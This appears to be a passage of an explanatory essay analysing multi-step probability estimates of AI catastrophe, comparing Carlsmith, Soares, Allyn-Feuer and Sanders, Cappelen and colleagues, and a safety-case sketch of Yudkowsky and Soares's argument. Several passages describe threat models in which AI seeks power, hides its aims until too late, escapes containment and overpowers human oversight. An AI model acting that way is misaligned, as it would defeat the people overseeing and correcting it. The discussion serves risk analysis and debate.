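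The charge of committing the "multiple-stage fallacy" has more force when the probabilities are guesses about events that have never happened, as they are in most arguments about AI catastrophe. Even for those arguments, nobody has shown how often people commit the fallacy. Yudkowsky gave two examples, one of them disputed, and Kaufman asked for more. Some critics disliked the name because it lets people dismiss an estimate for having stages, without finding an error in it.

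People also tend to make the opposite error, overestimating the chance that a series of likely events will all happen, as Bar-Hillel's gambles suggested. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, thinks Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain this. In daily life, success at one stage is often a sign of success at the next, so people who don't multiply the separate probabilities are often closer to the truth than people who do. The habit of not multiplying misleads people only when the events are independent.

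### Is 5 percent too low?

Carlsmith discussed all three errors in his report. He gave conditional probabilities and accepted that his figure was a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the six premises was false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. To test whether the number of premises had biased him, he rewrote the argument with three and again got about 5 percent. He also wrote versions in which each premise described things going well. He admitted that these were weak tests, since he was already used to thinking in six steps.

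Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the figure was "much too low". Soares also gave probabilities for a three-step version, so readers can see where he and Carlsmith disagree.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070. | 65% | 85% |
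| Making them safe is much harder than making them attractive to use. | 35% | 95% |
| Systems in use cause an existential catastrophe. | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

The totals differ by a factor of 17 although the number of steps is the same. Nearly all the gap comes from the second and third rows, which concern how hard it is to control AI systems and how well people would respond to early accidents. Extending Soares's argument to six steps with the same average confidence would still give 59 percent. The multiple-stage fallacy may have affected how Carlsmith chose his numbers, but the length of his argument explains little of the disagreement.

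Soares also objected that Carlsmith had broken down catastrophe into things that must go wrong, when he should have broken down survival into things that must go right. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) argues that survival has several requirements. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment (giving AI systems the goals their developers intend), the organisations that build the systems have to manage them safely, and somebody needs a plan for using them that prevents others from destroying the world. Soares put the chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people now alive at more than 90 percent. Kaj Sotala had made a related argument in a 2018 chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, which describes several ways AI could cause a disaster, any one of which would be enough.

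Others agreed that the framing mattered. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* distinguishes avoiding a catastrophe from reaching a state where a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Under the second framing, a world that gets through 2070 by luck has not yet succeeded. According to *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*, forecasts like Carlsmith's can miss important dangers because they describe only one way that things could go wrong.

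Some of these dangers were outside Carlsmith's question. For instance, he excluded cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, because the AI would not be seeking power for itself. Adding such cases would raise the total risk from AI without showing that 5 percent was a bad estimate of the narrower risk he was considering. Soares's requirements need the same scrutiny as Carlsmith's premises. If a world with mediocre organisations could survive because alignment turned out to be easy, good management is not strictly necessary, and counting it as a requirement makes ruin look more likely than it is.

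Carlsmith's other defence was that using fewer premises can also mislead, because a short argument may hide how many things it requires. The same problem arises in safety cases, where leaving out an assumption raises the score without making the system safer.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, has the longest of these chains. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. The judges' own estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 percent.

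| Step by 2043, assuming the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms. | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans. | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work. | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers. | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands enormously. | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress. | 70% |
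| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising caution. | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress. | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress. | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress. | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They answered two of Yudkowsky's three charges, saying that they had made the steps general enough to cover different routes and had considered how each step would affect the next. For example, they expected more wars and more regulation in a world where AGI was close. They did not discuss the third charge, that people avoid assigning probabilities near 100 percent.

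The third step, on cost, lowers their total more than the last five steps combined. Those five make up half the chain, but removing all of them would raise the total only from 0.4 to 1.1 percent, so length is not the main reason the total is low. They began the cost step with a guess that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, with wide uncertainty about whether AGI would need more or less. They estimated that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less efficient than brains, and expected hardware to improve by no more than a factor of about 100 within 15 years.

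The first three steps look more likely in late 2026 than they did in 2023. AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous problems in mathematics. On the second step, companies have used reinforcement learning to train models in months to do work that people take years to learn, though this applies much more to work on computers than to physical skills. On the third, models do this work with far less computing power than the estimate for the brain. Matching that estimate would take thousands of today's best chips for each human equivalent. None of this meets the contest's definition, because models still can't do nearly all valuable work and general-purpose robots are further behind.

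Putting the first three steps at 95, 80 and 60 percent today would raise the total to 4.7 percent, almost 12 times the original. Treating all three as certain would raise it to 10 percent. The later steps would change too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders named computing needs as the largest uncertainty in the fifth step, because if fewer chips are needed, fewer factories have to be built. Raising that step from 46 to 90 percent, with the first three certain, gives 20 percent. One discovery about computing can therefore raise the probabilities of several steps at once, and someone who updated only the third step would repeat Silver's error. The deadline is still about 16 years away, so nobody can yet say whether the original estimate was good.

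The estimate is also weaker evidence about catastrophe than its size suggests. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish between dangers from AI that does a lot of ordinary work cheaply and dangers from a superintelligent system that does something exceptional once, such as designing a weapon that kills everyone. Cost hardly matters for the second kind. Even if their third, fourth and fifth steps all failed, someone could still build one very expensive, very dangerous machine.

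### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other side. They start from a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Then they ask what could make one of those premises false. They find four main survival stories:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
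- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make it so.
- Alignment means that powerful AI systems exist, but that their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight means that people can reliably detect and disable systems that would try.

Humanity survives if any of the four comes true, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. Like Carlsmith, they multiply conditional probabilities, with each story's chance of success assuming that the earlier ones have failed. They work through several possible views:

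| View | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Hopes for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Hopes for alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

The strong optimist assigns each story nine times the probability that the pessimist does, and their final estimates differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues think that the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable and that the risk is at least about 5 percent.

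This argument has nearly the same form as Carlsmith's. Denying any one of his premises produces a survival story, and the claim that all four survival stories fail is still a conjunction. The difference is that sceptics now have to tell the speculative story. A reader who doubts each step of a detailed disaster may also doubt that every country would obey a worldwide ban, and this second doubt raises the estimate of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues say openly that they want to put the burden of proof on sceptics.

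*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes this as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out. That may suit a cautious decision-maker, but the assumption itself needs support. Another critic in the same journal said Cappelen and colleagues had not shown that powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with humans. Cappelen and colleagues reply that people may be unable to deter systems far more powerful than themselves, and that they are considering a period of thousands of years. That period makes their figures hard to compare with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070.

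The moderate optimist's 6 percent depends on how many survival stories there are. A fifth with a 50 percent chance would halve it. It also depends on the stories not failing together. In a fierce race between companies, a ban, careful alignment and good oversight might all become less likely. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a world in which each story fails 90 percent of the time, and an 80 percent chance of one in which each fails 40 percent of the time. Each story taken separately still has a 50 percent chance of failing, but all four fail 15 percent of the time instead of 6. (These are the same numbers as in the example of Trump's stages, with failures in place of victories.)

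Making one story more likely can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an accident could persuade the world to ban dangerous research. If so, better oversight might make a ban less likely by preventing the accident. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a similar conflict among routes to catastrophe, in which restricting access to powerful models may reduce some dangers but also help a small group concentrate power. Adding up the routes to either outcome as though they were unrelated would miss these conflicts.

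### Choosing which outcome to divide

People who tend to give each step a middling probability can get almost any answer, without learning anything new about AI, by choosing which outcome to break into steps. For example, someone who gives 60 percent to every step will get about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from a list of six things that must all happen for AI to cause one. If the list is instead six things that must all happen for humanity to survive, the chance of survival is about 5 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 95 percent.

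*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes another way to make an event look likely: list many routes to it and slightly overestimate the probability of each. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 1 percent chance, the total is 10 percent. Someone who gives each route 5 percent, because any lower figure seems unreasonable, will get 50 percent. People seldom add up the probabilities, and instead say that the case for catastrophe "is disjunctive" and leave the listener to imagine a large total. Support theory would predict that the listener does so, since listing the ways an event could happen makes it seem more likely.

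The number of steps therefore favours neither side. It is more useful to ask whether each step is necessary and how a missing item would change the estimate. Carlsmith's premises describe one family of catastrophes, so any other family would raise the total risk. Cappelen and colleagues list ways to survive, so a way they missed would lower it. An unnecessary step makes transformative AI look too unlikely in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument, and survival look too unlikely in Soares's.

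Carlsmith's versions with the wording reversed suggest a simple check. A person can estimate the chance of catastrophe from a list of things that would have to go wrong and, on another day, the chance of survival from a list of things that would have to go right. The two answers should add up to 100 percent. If they add up to 10 percent, as they would for the person who gives every item 60 percent, at least one of the estimates is badly wrong. A total of 100 percent is less informative, because someone who remembers the first answer can adjust the second to match.

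### A bestseller's argument written as a structured case

Yudkowsky and Soares published their argument in 2025 as a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international treaty against building superintelligent AI. In 2026, Barrett and colleagues sketched the argument as a safety case. They used it as a difficult test of their method for making decision-makers show that they understand an argument. Their top-level claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with current techniques, it causes a civilisational catastrophe. They placed four subclaims under it, all of which must hold, and nine more under those.

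| Subclaim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is reachable with current techniques. | AI improves with more computing and data, and no barrier blocks the way. |
| It would not share human goals. | Developers can't specify or inspect what a model learns to want, most goals make power useful, and an AI indifferent to people could still kill them. |
| It would overpower human control. | It would gain a decisive advantage, and it would escape containment. |
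| The failure would be irreversible. | Nobody can learn from an extinction, and the AI would hide its aims until too late. |

The sketch is one interpretation of the book, and Yudkowsky, who warned against multiplying stages, might not accept it. Barrett and colleagues gave the subclaims no probabilities. If a reader gave each of the four an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, the chance that all four are true would be 41 percent. The first subclaim, that superintelligence is reachable, arguably doesn't belong in this calculation, because the top-level claim is about what happens *if* someone builds a superintelligence and wouldn't be false if nobody could. Leaving it out gives 51 percent. Whether superintelligence is reachable still matters for deciding how urgent a treaty is.

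Writing the argument out exposed gaps that are easier to overlook in a book. Supporters of the treaty must also show that it is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must sign it now. Barrett and colleagues found that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these two claims much less fully. Some of the evidence comes from experiments on narrow AI systems, and researchers dispute whether it applies to language models. AI may not keep improving with more computing power all the way to superintelligence. The argument also leaves out other training methods that might produce safer systems, and other dangers, such as people misusing weaker AI. Barrett and colleagues suspected that nobody could answer all the serious defeaters.

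Such an argument would fail as a safety case, but an argument for danger doesn't have to meet that standard. Barrett and colleagues note that the top-level claim could serve as a defeater for a claim that superintelligence will be safe enough. At 41 percent, it would be far too weak to show that everyone will die, but more than strong enough to defeat a safety case that had to keep the risk of extinction below 1 percent. Even Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 percent would be enough. A developer who pointed out that the argument for catastrophe had many uncertain steps would still have to show that at least one of them was very probably false.

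The sensible response depends on the last subclaim. For systems nobody has built before, Barrett and colleagues recommend decisions that increase understanding, such as gradual deployment. That works if people can still learn from the first serious failure. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they could, and if they are right, people would find out from gradual deployment only when it caused the catastrophe. A treaty also has drawbacks, including delays to medicine and science and the risk that other countries ignore it, but governments could later withdraw from it.
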